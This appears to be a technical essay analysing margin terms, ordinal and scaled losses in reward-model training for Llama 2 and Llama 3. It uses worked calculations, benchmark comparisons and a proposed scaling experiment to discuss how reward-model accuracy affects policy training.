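| Share preferring A | No margin | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
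| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

A constant margin never changes the order, since the gap is positive exactly when more than half of the annotators prefer A. But it inflates the gap, most of all when the vote is close. With a margin of 3, a 55% majority produces a larger gap than a 75% majority does without a margin. The gap also no longer equals the logarithm of the odds. Putting the table's 1.78 into the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would give a prediction that 86% of people prefer A, when the true figure is 75%.

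Llama 2's margin isn't constant, however, and once it depends on the rating it can reverse the order. Suppose that 60% of the annotators find A "negligibly better" (margin 0) and 40% find B "significantly better" (margin 3). The balance is now

0.6 × [1 − σ(d)] = 0.4 × [1 − σ(−d − 3)]

which gives d = −0.48. B scores higher, although most annotators chose A. Without the margin, d would be +0.41.

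A margin tied to ratings makes the reward scores depend on the strength of votes as well as their number. When the two scores are equal, a vote with no margin has a gradient weight of 0.5 and a vote with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.953, so one strong vote counts for about 1.9 weak ones. If only the votes for B are strong, B scores higher once it has more than 34.4% of the votes. Since no gradient weight can exceed 1, even a very large margin couldn't make a strong vote count for more than two of these weak ones, so B always scores lower if it has less than a third of the votes.

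The reversal depends heavily on the margins. With the small margins, the same 60/40 split leaves A ahead by 0.03, practically a tie. If the majority had rated A "slightly better" instead of "negligibly better", the large margins would leave A ahead by 0.40, almost exactly as far as with no margin.

A reversal may not be a mistake. Suppose A is smoothly worded but gives the arrival time as 15:05, while B is clumsy but gives the correct time, 15:45. Six in ten annotators don't check the calculation and mildly prefer A for its prose. The other four notice the error and rate B "significantly better". The margin term then ranks B first, whereas the ordinary loss, which depends only on the number of votes, would rank A first.

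The argument against the margin term is that the loss doesn't correct for differences in how annotators use the rating scale. An annotator who calls every preference "significantly better" has nearly twice the influence of a cautious one who calls the same differences negligible, and NVIDIA's two contractors for HelpSteer3 appeared to use the scale quite differently. In a real dataset, different annotators also judge similar pairs, so one group's rating habits can determine how the reward model scores a whole type of response.

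### "Slightly better" becomes "at least slightly better"

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the margin is not based on a mathematical model of how annotators choose ratings. Developers have to set its values by hand, and set them again whenever the rating scale changes.

With the margin term, the formula is not a probability model of the annotators' choices, because its probabilities don't add up to 1. In the example with a 75% majority and a constant margin of 1, the best gap is 1.78. At that gap, the formula gives a probability of 0.686 that A wins and 0.058 that B wins, for a total of 0.744. The remaining 0.256 belongs to no outcome, even though every annotator chose A or B.

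As an alternative, Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for ratings. It divides reward gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and training fits the thresholds between intervals together with the scores. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers A at least as strongly as a given rating is σ(gap − threshold).

That is the expression inside Llama 2's loss, with the margin as the threshold. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", so the rating is never evidence that the difference is small. The missing 0.256 is the probability that the preference is too weak to reach the threshold in either direction.

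The ordered logit model and the margin loss push in opposite directions when the reward model has overestimated a gap. If the large margins serve as thresholds, "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 2. When an annotator gives this rating to a pair whose gap is currently 4, the ordered logit model pushes the gap down with a weight of 0.83. The margin loss still pushes it up, but with a weight of only 0.05.

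### Llama 2's test of the margin

Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model without a margin, with the small margins and with the large ones. They then measured how often each version agreed with the annotators on held-out helpfulness pairs:

| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
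| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs, where the small margin raised accuracy by 1.3 points and the large margin by 1.6. The large margin was slightly better than the small one at the top three levels, but on near-equal pairs it was 0.2 points worse than no margin. On average, the small margin was 0.1 points better than the large one.

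The gradient weights may explain this pattern. When all scores are equal, a "significantly better" pair counts 1.5 times as much as a near-equal pair with the small margins and 1.9 times as much with the large ones. At a score gap of 1, the ratios are 1.9 and 3.3. Larger margins therefore concentrate training on clear differences, so the network learns less about subtle ones.

The gain in average accuracy is small because pairs with a clear difference, those rated "significantly better", were a minority of the test, at most about a third judging by the published percentages. But Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the chat model, and the large margin did best on them.

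The half-point gain in average accuracy could also be partly luck. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of its 14 weekly batches, so the helpfulness test probably had no more than 14,000 pairs. If two versions of the reward model disagreed on one pair in ten, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.27 points, and the gain of 0.5 would be just under two standard errors. The gains on strongly rated pairs are bigger but are measured on fewer examples. Touvron and colleagues don't report error ranges or repeated training runs for this test.

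### Two peaks in the scores

The margin had a clearer effect on the score distribution. Touvron and colleagues plotted histograms of the scores that each version gave to the test responses. With the margin, the scores moved towards the extremes and formed two groups, one high and one low. The large margin made this split more pronounced.

The derivation above suggests one reason. As support for a response rises from 45% to 55%, the best gap moves from −0.20 to +0.20 without a margin, but from −1.55 to +1.55 with a margin of 3, so few gaps remain near zero. This effect must be weaker in the real data, because annotators usually give close calls a low rating, which has little or no margin.

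The scale of the plot could also contribute to the second peak. Elsewhere in the paper, Touvron and colleagues report scores after applying the logistic function. If the histograms also show transformed scores, stretching the raw scores would be enough to create a second peak. Raw scores that follow a bell curve around zero form one peak after the transformation if their standard deviation is below about 1.41, and two if it is above.

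For rejection sampling, stretched scores do no harm, because only the order of the responses to one prompt matters. Touvron and colleagues warn, however, that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and they recommend future work on calibrating the scores. They name proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Meta added for the last versions of Llama 2's chat model. In PPO, the policy is trained on

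reward − β × distance from the starting model

with β set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If all the rewards double and β stays the same, the penalty has half as much influence, and the policy can drift further from the starting model.

To balance the reward against this penalty, Meta first whitened the scores, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Whitening undoes uniform stretching, but it can't merge two peaks into one. Suppose half the responses score close to −1 after whitening and the other half close to +1. A policy then gains about 2 points by moving a response from the lower group to the upper one, and almost nothing by turning a good response into an excellent one.

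Meta also used a fixed cut-off of 0.15 for safety scores on the scale from 0 to 1. When a response scored below it, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score as the reward. A raw safety score of −1.2 converts to 0.23, so the response would pass. If a different margin stretched the raw scores by a factor of 1.6, the same response would get 0.13 and fall below the cut-off, so changing the margin could require a new cut-off.

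In a separate check, three annotators rated the quality of each response on a seven-point scale. Despite the two peaks in the scores, Touvron and colleagues found the reward models well calibrated with these ratings overall, and concluded that the scores were usable for single responses even though the loss compared only pairs.

### Multipliers and soft labels

Two other ways of using ratings are easy to confuse with the margin. The first is the scaled loss of Wang and colleagues, which multiplies the whole loss by the rating:

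loss = −w × log σ(gap)

Here w is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe this weighting as moving the margin term outside the logarithm. Unlike Llama 2's loss, the weighted loss doesn't build in an assumption about how far apart the scores should be. If all ratings are the same, the multiplier doesn't change the best gap, which stays at 1.10 for a 75% majority.

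Some papers call this multiplier a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that is actually the scaled loss, with multipliers of 1, 3 and 10. It takes the idea from INF-ORM, an earlier reward model for which GPT-4o judged how much better the chosen response was. A multiplier of 10 makes a pair count ten times. Using the same 10 as the margin in Llama 2's formula would instead multiply the strength of the rejected response by about 22,000, and the pair would keep almost its full weight in training until the score gap approached 10.

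The second device is the soft label, which Afsharrad and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues. It treats a rating as a probability p that the chosen response really is better:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

For four rating levels, p might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Setting p = 0.5 gives the loss that Crome, the method that trains on rewritten responses, uses for artificial ties.

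The comparison below uses the strongest rating for each device. A positive number means the loss pushes the gap up, and a negative number means it pushes the gap down.

| Loss | Push at gap −2 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 5 | Best gap if all annotators agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.007 | no limit |
| Margin of 3 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.119 | no limit |
| Multiplier of 3 | 2.642 | 0.807 | 0.020 | no limit |
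| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.831 | 0.219 | −0.043 | 2.94 |

When the score gap is 1, the margin and the multiplier have almost the same effect on the scores, which may be why people confuse them. The multiplier has its greatest effect on pairs in the wrong order, whereas the margin keeps widening gaps that are already large. Only the soft label limits the gap when everyone agrees. At the lowest rating, with p = 0.65, that limit is 0.62, so a weak preference can shrink a larger gap.

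## Why might the margin stop helping as the data grows?

Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". It published no curve or table showing this, and it didn't say how much data it had when the improvement became too small to matter. The wording suggests the margin still helped a little, though less than before.

Meta changed more than the size of the dataset between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It started Llama 2's reward model from a chat model and Llama 3's from a pre-trained checkpoint. For Llama 3, it also discarded pairs with weak ratings and added edited responses. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta kept all of this fixed and varied only the amount of data, or tested the margin again in later rounds, when the responses had also improved.

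Meta does not explain why the improvement diminished. The explanations below are inferences from how the loss works, and the calculations come from the formulas, not from published findings.

### Many choices can replace a rating

The rating is the only sign of how much better the chosen response is when there is just one comparison. Across many similar comparisons, the share of annotators who choose each response also indicates this. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a correct arrival time to a wrong one, while 60% prefer an answer without general advice about delays to one with it. A model trained with the ordinary loss then learns a reward gap of 2.94 for the error and 0.41 for the advice, without using any ratings.

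The ordered logit model, which assigns each rating an interval of reward gaps, can be used to calculate how much information a rating adds. Suppose annotators choose ratings as this model describes, with Llama 2's large margins as the thresholds. If the true gap is 1, a rated judgement provides about 1.6 times as much Fisher information about the gap as a choice without a rating. (The inverse of Fisher information is roughly the variance of the best estimate.) The factor is 1.3 if the two responses are equally good. It rises to 6.3 if the gap is 3, because nearly everyone then makes the same choice and only the ratings still vary.

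For a true gap of 1, the typical error in the estimated gap is roughly:

| Judgements of similar pairs | Error without ratings | Error with ratings | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

A hundredfold increase in data divides the benefit by ten, which fits Meta's description well. But the ratio between the two errors stays the same, so a rated dataset of any size is as useful as an unrated one 1.6 times as large. The resulting gain in accuracy depends on how much extra data would help. If each doubling of the data raises accuracy by 1 point, ratings add about 0.7 points at any dataset size. They add less only when the accuracy curve flattens, so if a doubling adds just 0.2 points, ratings add 0.14.

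Llama 2's reward models were still improving when Meta stopped collecting data. This explanation therefore holds only if the curve flattened later, and Meta hasn't published the curve for Llama 3. The figures also overstate the margin's benefit, because the margin uses the ratings less efficiently than the ordered logit model does.

### A distortion that more data can't remove

More data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a loss whose minimum is at the wrong value. In the earlier example of a 75% majority and a constant margin of 1, the gap that minimises the loss is 0.68 too large however many judgements the dataset contains. That distortion is more than ten times the benefit of ratings at 100 judgements in the table above.

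Rejection sampling and most accuracy tests depend only on the order of the scores. The margin can reverse that order only when a minority of raters gives stronger ratings than the majority, and more data doesn't undo such a reversal. If developers needed accurate gaps between scores, the margin would do more harm than good even with little data.

If this explanation is right, a reward model with a margin should eventually become less accurate than one without as the data grows. Meta reports only that the improvement got smaller. The only hint of harm in Llama 2's test is the large margin's slightly lower accuracy on near-equal pairs, which could easily be chance.

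The margin may also mainly speed up training. In the earlier example with freely moving scores, the ordinary loss would need about 127 gradient steps to reach the gap that a margin of 3 produces in ten. One pass through the data may include that many updates on a particular kind of difference only if the dataset is large. The extra separation would matter most for subtle differences that the network has only begun to learn.

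### What filtering and editing leave for the margin

Meta filters out pairs with weak preference ratings for Llama 3, so only two of Llama 2's large margins, 3 and 2, would still be in use, and the rating would hardly affect training. When a pair's two scores are equal, a margin of 3 gives the pair only 8% more gradient weight than a margin of 2, whereas Llama 2's strongest pairs had 1.9 times the weight of its weakest. A margin that is nearly the same for every pair mostly spreads the scores further apart.

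The filter also stretches the learned gaps between responses. Suppose the true gap between responses A and B is 1 and annotators follow the ordered logit model with the same thresholds. Then 26.9% of them rate A at least "better" than B, and 4.7% rate B at least "better" than A. After the filter removes the weaker ratings, 85% of the remaining judgements favour A, up from 73%. Training with the ordinary loss therefore produces a gap of 1.74. A true gap of 2 becomes 3.33, and a true gap of 3 becomes 4.69. So part of the separation that the margin produced in Llama 2 would appear in Llama 3 without a margin.

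These effects don't depend on the amount of data, because the same filter would make the margin nearly constant in a dataset of any size. They fit Meta's stated reason only indirectly, in that a developer with plenty of comparisons can more easily discard the weak ones.

Edited responses also limit where the margin can be applied, because Meta describes no rating for them. Developers could reuse the original comparison's rating for the pair of edited and rejected responses, assuming that an edit makes the difference at least as large, but the pair of edited and chosen responses has no rating to reuse.

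Setting the margin to zero for the pair of edited and chosen responses would reduce the edit's influence. In the earlier worked example, which had no margins, this pair accounts for 47% of the total gradient weight. If the other two pairs get a margin of 3, their weights rise to 0.858 and 0.881, and the edit's share falls to 21%. The chosen response would then get a net upward push of 0.431 instead of a downward push of 0.181, so training would do less to separate it from its improved version. Any nonzero margin for this pair would be a guess, since the edit might have changed one comma or the whole answer.

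This gives Meta a practical reason to remove the margin, although Meta doesn't mention it. It would also make the margin less useful over time if annotators edited a growing share of responses, but the share edited in each round is unknown.

### Comparing ordinary, margin and scaled losses

In 2024, several research groups tried adaptive margins, which a model estimates for each pair so that annotators don't have to rate it. Others compared fixed ways of using ratings that annotators had already given.

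If the margin helps most when data are scarce, it should have done well in the tests for HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 6,766 pairs, less than half a percent of the number Meta collected for Llama 2. They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and used margins of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They also tried the scaled loss, with the same numbers as multipliers. In a second set of runs, they started from a model that they had already trained to predict helpfulness grades. The RewardBench scores were:

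| Starting point | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

From the ordinary starting point, the margin added nothing to the average. It raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8 and the score on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3 to 78.5. In the second set of runs, training with the margin scored 0.3 points higher than training with the ordinary loss, but only matched the helpfulness model that training started from, which already scored 93.0. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score in this range has a standard error of about half a point if all tasks count equally, which makes a gain of 0.3 points weak evidence. The team also trained several versions of each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so every figure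 partly reflects luck.

The result counts against the idea that a margin helps whenever data is scarce. However, these labels were unusually clean, because each one combined several annotations of the same pair and the team had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed. The choices may already have contained much of the information a rating would add to a single hurried judgement.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the high loss that the margin gives some correct predictions. If annotators rated a response "much better" and the reward model already scores it 1 point above the other response, the loss is 2.127 with the margin, 0.940 with the scaled loss and 0.313 with the ordinary loss. They argue that such a high loss could push the model away from predictions it has already got right. The gradient for that pair still widens the gap in the right direction, so any harm would have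 to be to other pairs. Since all scores depend on the same weights, widening a gap that is already correct can undo progress on a pair that is still in the wrong order.

When the reward model instead prefers the wrong response by 3 points, with the same rating, the scaled loss is 9.146 and the margin loss is 6.002. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more labelling errors when the difference between responses is slight, so giving more weight to strong preferences should make training less sensitive to errors.

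A larger comparison tested margins that ignore ratings. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2 27B on about 82,000 pairs with each of eight losses. The ordinary loss had the highest RewardBench average, at 93.8. The hinge loss scored 93.3, and a squared loss, (gap − m)² with a fixed margin m, scored 92.3. The squared loss pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores towards m, shrinking larger gaps as well as widening smaller ones. It scored 90.2 on chat, compared with 95.8 for the ordinary loss, but did slightly better on safety and reasoning.

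Neither formula is Llama 2's margin loss, and most of the labels came from models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of human ratings. It is more relevant to Llama 3 after filtering, when the margin would have been almost the same for every pair. At 82,000 pairs, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from aiming for a fixed distance between scores.

They also found that a larger dataset can be worse. The same base model scored 93.8 with their selected pairs, 92.6 with the 378,000 pairs they selected from, and 88.1 with a different public collection of about 700,000. In a comparison like this, a margin might seem to help less as the data grows only because the added labels are poorer.

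Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,476 comparisons, because it had worked well before. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model and report no new comparison of losses, so it's unclear whether the scaled loss keeps its advantage with more data. The mix of data did affect accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which some right and wrong answers differ by a single word. Training only on the 8,063 multilingual comparisons gave 82.4%, while training on the whole dataset gave 78.5%.

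The same paper also weakens the evidence for the scaled loss. The earlier comparisons of losses, including the one that put scaling 1.2 points ahead, all used RewardBench, which the paper rejects as a test of strong reward models. The best models score above 95% on it, and some tasks contain clues unrelated to quality. In the mathematics tasks, for instance, the correct answers use a different format from the wrong ones.

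At the largest scale, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million pairs with the ordinary loss alone. Their main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in their comparison, averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters and a scaled loss. A strong reward model evidently doesn't need ratings, but the 26 million pairs could account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues didn't test a margin on the same data.

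They may not have had suitable ratings for testing a margin. They gathered the pairs from more than 40 public sources and used language models to check most of the labels. Such a collection might have no ratings, and any it did have would not share a common scale. Margins could also disappear as datasets grow because it is easier to merge millions of choices than millions of ratings from different annotators.

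Skywork-Reward-V2 also shows that accuracy need not level off at a particular number of pairs. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked ones brought no improvement over the starting reward model, while checked data kept improving the average score. If ratings are worth a fixed multiple of unrated data, they could stay useful in a very large clean dataset and have little effect in a smaller noisy one.

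### Learning the thresholds from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues fit the thresholds of the ordered logit model together with the reward scores. The probability of a rating in favour of response A is

P(rating) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

where the thresholds mark the ends of the rating's interval and the strongest rating has no upper limit. The loss is −log P(rating). Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3, with the same values on the negative side for B, and the current gap is 1. The model then expects these ratings:

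| Rating | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A much better | 0.119 |
| A better | 0.150 |
| A slightly better | 0.231 |
| About equal | 0.381 |
| B slightly better | 0.072 |
| B better | 0.029 |
| B much better | 0.018 |

The model can also learn from pairs rated "about equal", because such a rating pulls the two scores together.

When the thresholds are learned, training could increase them and the scores without limit, because multiplying both by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further once every gap falls in the interval for its rating. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on the squared thresholds. In the version that worked best, each threshold for A is as far from zero as the corresponding one for B.

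They compared this symmetric version with the margin loss and the scaled loss, using three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The HelpSteer2 preference data contain 9,125 comparisons including ties, less than a quarter as many as HelpSteer3. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Training data and base model | RewardBench: margin | RewardBench: scaled | RewardBench: ordinal | RM-Bench: margin | RM-Bench: scaled | RM-Bench: ordinal |
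| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |

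The ordinal loss beat the margin in five of six cases on RewardBench, tying in the other, and in four of six on RM-Bench. It beat the scaled loss less consistently, winning only three of six cases on RewardBench. The scaled loss beat the margin five times on RewardBench but only twice on RM-Bench, so its advantage over the margin in the HelpSteer2-Preference tests may partly reflect the choice of benchmark.

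The table does not clearly show that the advantage of learned thresholds depends on having little data. On RewardBench, the average gain over the margin was 2.4 points with HelpSteer2 and 3.8 points with the larger HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench, the gain fell from 1.5 points to 0.4. The two datasets also differ in subject and language, and both are far smaller than Llama 2's dataset.

These comparisons don't include the ordinary loss, but Afsharrad and colleagues tested it separately against the ordinal loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The model trained with the ordinary loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the one trained with the ordinal loss made 282. The average distance by which the wrong response won was also smaller with the ordinal loss, at 0.501 instead of 3.827. Some of that difference may come from a smaller scale, because dividing every score by the same number would reduce the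 distance without correcting any error.

All models in this study trained for eight passes through the data. Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass over the HelpSteer2 preferences led to overfitting. Long training could hurt the margin loss more than the ordinal loss, because the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already large, while the ordinal loss can narrow them. The results might differ after a single pass.

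Learned thresholds address one weakness of the margin, its dependence on how annotators use the scale. When the team shifted ratings by one level in some or all of the dataset, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original ratings. If two contractors used the scale differently, learning separate thresholds for each would be a natural extension.

### Using only the order of strengths

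ResponseRank ranks comparisons by strength of preference and needs no thresholds. Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons only within groups, such as those by the same annotator, so an annotator who calls everything "much better" has no more influence than a cautious one.

The team tested ResponseRank in simulations with known rewards, using artificial response times to indicate how strong each preference was. They varied the amount of training data and ran each setting 100 times. ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% as much data as the ordinary loss to reach the same result. Shuffling the response times removed this benefit, so it came from the information about preference strength.

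These savings are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 times as many ordinary comparisons, close to the 1.3 to 1.6 calculated above for responses of equal or similar quality. The match could be a coincidence, since the two calculations involve different kinds of strength signal. But in both, information about strength works like additional data, so its effect on accuracy should shrink once adding data no longer helps much.

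Llama 2's margin was based on how strongly annotators said they preferred one response. In the small test on human data described earlier, this kind of information helped far less than agreement between annotators. But a developer who collects only one judgement per pair can't measure agreement.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the reward model's single score with a probability for each of several ordered quality grades. This changes both the output and the loss, so a comparison with an ordinary reward model can't isolate the effect of the ratings at any dataset size.

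### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared reward models trained with and without Llama 2's margin on datasets of increasing size. To do this, researchers would draw random subsets from one large set of human comparisons rated on a single scale. Each subset would contain the smaller ones and have the same mix of subjects. HelpSteer3-Preference is large enough for subsets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Only a company with a collection like Meta's could extend the experiment to a million.

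Researchers could train a reward model at each data size with the ordinary loss, with Llama 2's margins, and with the same margins shuffled among the pairs. If the shuffled margins worked just as well, the benefit would come from stretching the scores and not from the ratings. Each loss would need its own learning rate, since Wang and colleagues found that the best rate differed between the ordinary and margin losses.

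Repeating the runs with Meta's filter, and then with different shares of edited responses, would help separate the explanations:

| Possible cause | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated choices replace ratings | The gain shrinks as the accuracy curve flattens, even without filtering |
| The margin distorts the scores | The margin eventually does worse than the ordinary loss, mainly on close pairs |
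| The filter makes the margin nearly constant | Most of the gain disappears after filtering, at every dataset size |
| Edits have no ratings | The gain falls as the share of edits rises, with the total amount of data unchanged |

The experiment would need a large test set because the effect is small. Suppose the margin's gain in accuracy falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1 as the dataset grows, and the models with and without a margin disagree on one test pair in ten. Detecting that fall at two standard errors would take about 50,000 held-out pairs, several times as many as Llama 2's helpfulness test probably had. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run with different random seeds, since two runs with the same loss can easily differ by half a point.

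## Do these choices change the model that is finally trained?

Meta reports no experiment showing how the edited responses, single-row training or the missing margin affected the finished Llama 3. It tested how single-row training affected the reward model's efficiency and accuracy, and it mentions the margin once, without specifying which measure had stopped improving. A change to the reward model can affect the policy only through the scores, so its effect depends on where Meta uses them.

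### Where Llama 3 uses the scores

Meta uses the scores to prepare data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the policy learns to reproduce given answers word by word. In rejection sampling, for example, Meta uses the best-scoring of 10 to 30 answers as a training example.

Meta also filters its training data by quality. An example counts as high quality if its reward score is in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gives it full marks. The two methods often disagreed, but Meta kept whatever passed either one because together they found the largest share of good examples in an internal test. A high reward score can therefore let in a bad example, but a low one can't exclude a good example that Llama 3 gives full marks.

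This filter compares answers to different prompts, which the pairwise ranking loss doesn't train the reward model to do. For instance, if the reward model scored every answer about train times 2 points too high, too many of those answers would pass. Meta doesn't report whether this happened.

A margin tends to stretch all the scores, which affects neither use because the order stays the same. That would be another reason to drop the margin for Llama 3, though Meta doesn't mention it. Stretching the scores could matter more for Llama 2, whose last versions used PPO.

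After fine-tuning, Meta trains the policy with DPO on the annotators' recent comparisons, without using reward scores. Edited responses could influence the policy directly here, but Meta doesn't say whether it uses them for DPO or which pairs it forms from a three-way ranking. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

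Two further details make the effect of any single choice harder to see. Meta averaged the weights of reward models trained with different data or settings, and did the same for the fine-tuned and DPO models. For tool use, it skipped rejection sampling, which had brought no gain, so the reward model could have affected that training only through the quality filter.

### How much could half a point of accuracy add?

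Touvron and colleagues expected that, other things being equal, a better reward model would translate directly into a better chat model. For rejection sampling, a rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that the scores and the true quality of a policy's answers both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The reward model then orders two random answers correctly with probability

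accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

and the answer it picks is better than the policy's average by ρ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.04 for K = 30. In standard deviations of answer quality, the gains are:

| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation ρ | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 63.0% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
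| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.65 |

The first two rows give the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model without a margin and with the small margin. The half-percentage-point difference between them adds 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Drawing 30 answers instead of 10 adds about 0.19 standard deviations, even with the weaker reward model.

In a blind comparison, answers picked with the margin would win just under 51% of the time against answers picked without it. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take more than 10,000 judgements. This calculation assumes that annotators make no mistakes, and a policy trained on the selected answers would probably gain only part of the advantage. The small difference helps explain why a company might test such changes on the reward model and not on the finished policy.

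### Accuracy and policy quality

The best evidence on selection comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In most of its tests, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The team then had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy on seven other tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported the same tendency for code and mathematics with a different policy.

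This supports Touvron and colleagues' expectation for selection, which Llama 3 relies on. But the 113 reward models differed widely in quality, so the correlation is weak evidence about differences of half a point. Malik and colleagues also graded the selected answers directly, whereas Meta trains a policy on the answers it selects.

The expectation holds less well for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy using PPO with 17 reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data raised that average to 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench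 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy, for instance Meta's own chat version of Llama instead of the Tülu version. Training a reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt. Llama 3's reward model and policy both start from Llama 3's pre-trained checkpoint, so Meta avoided the first problem.

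*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the weak link between accuracy and results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ among the answers the policy is likely to write. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt.

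Suppose a policy answers the train question with 15:45 half the time and 15:05 the other half. One reward model scores these answers 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.1 and −0.1. Both models are perfectly accurate, but their reward variances are 1 and 0.01, and training with the second initially pushes the policy towards 15:45 a tenth as strongly. Rejection sampling would pick the same answer with either model.

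Multiplying every score by ten would fix this only if the scores were small everywhere. A reward model can give widely different scores to answers on most prompts and still give nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Using an idealised model of the policy, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. However, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several answers.

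The researchers tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

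| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

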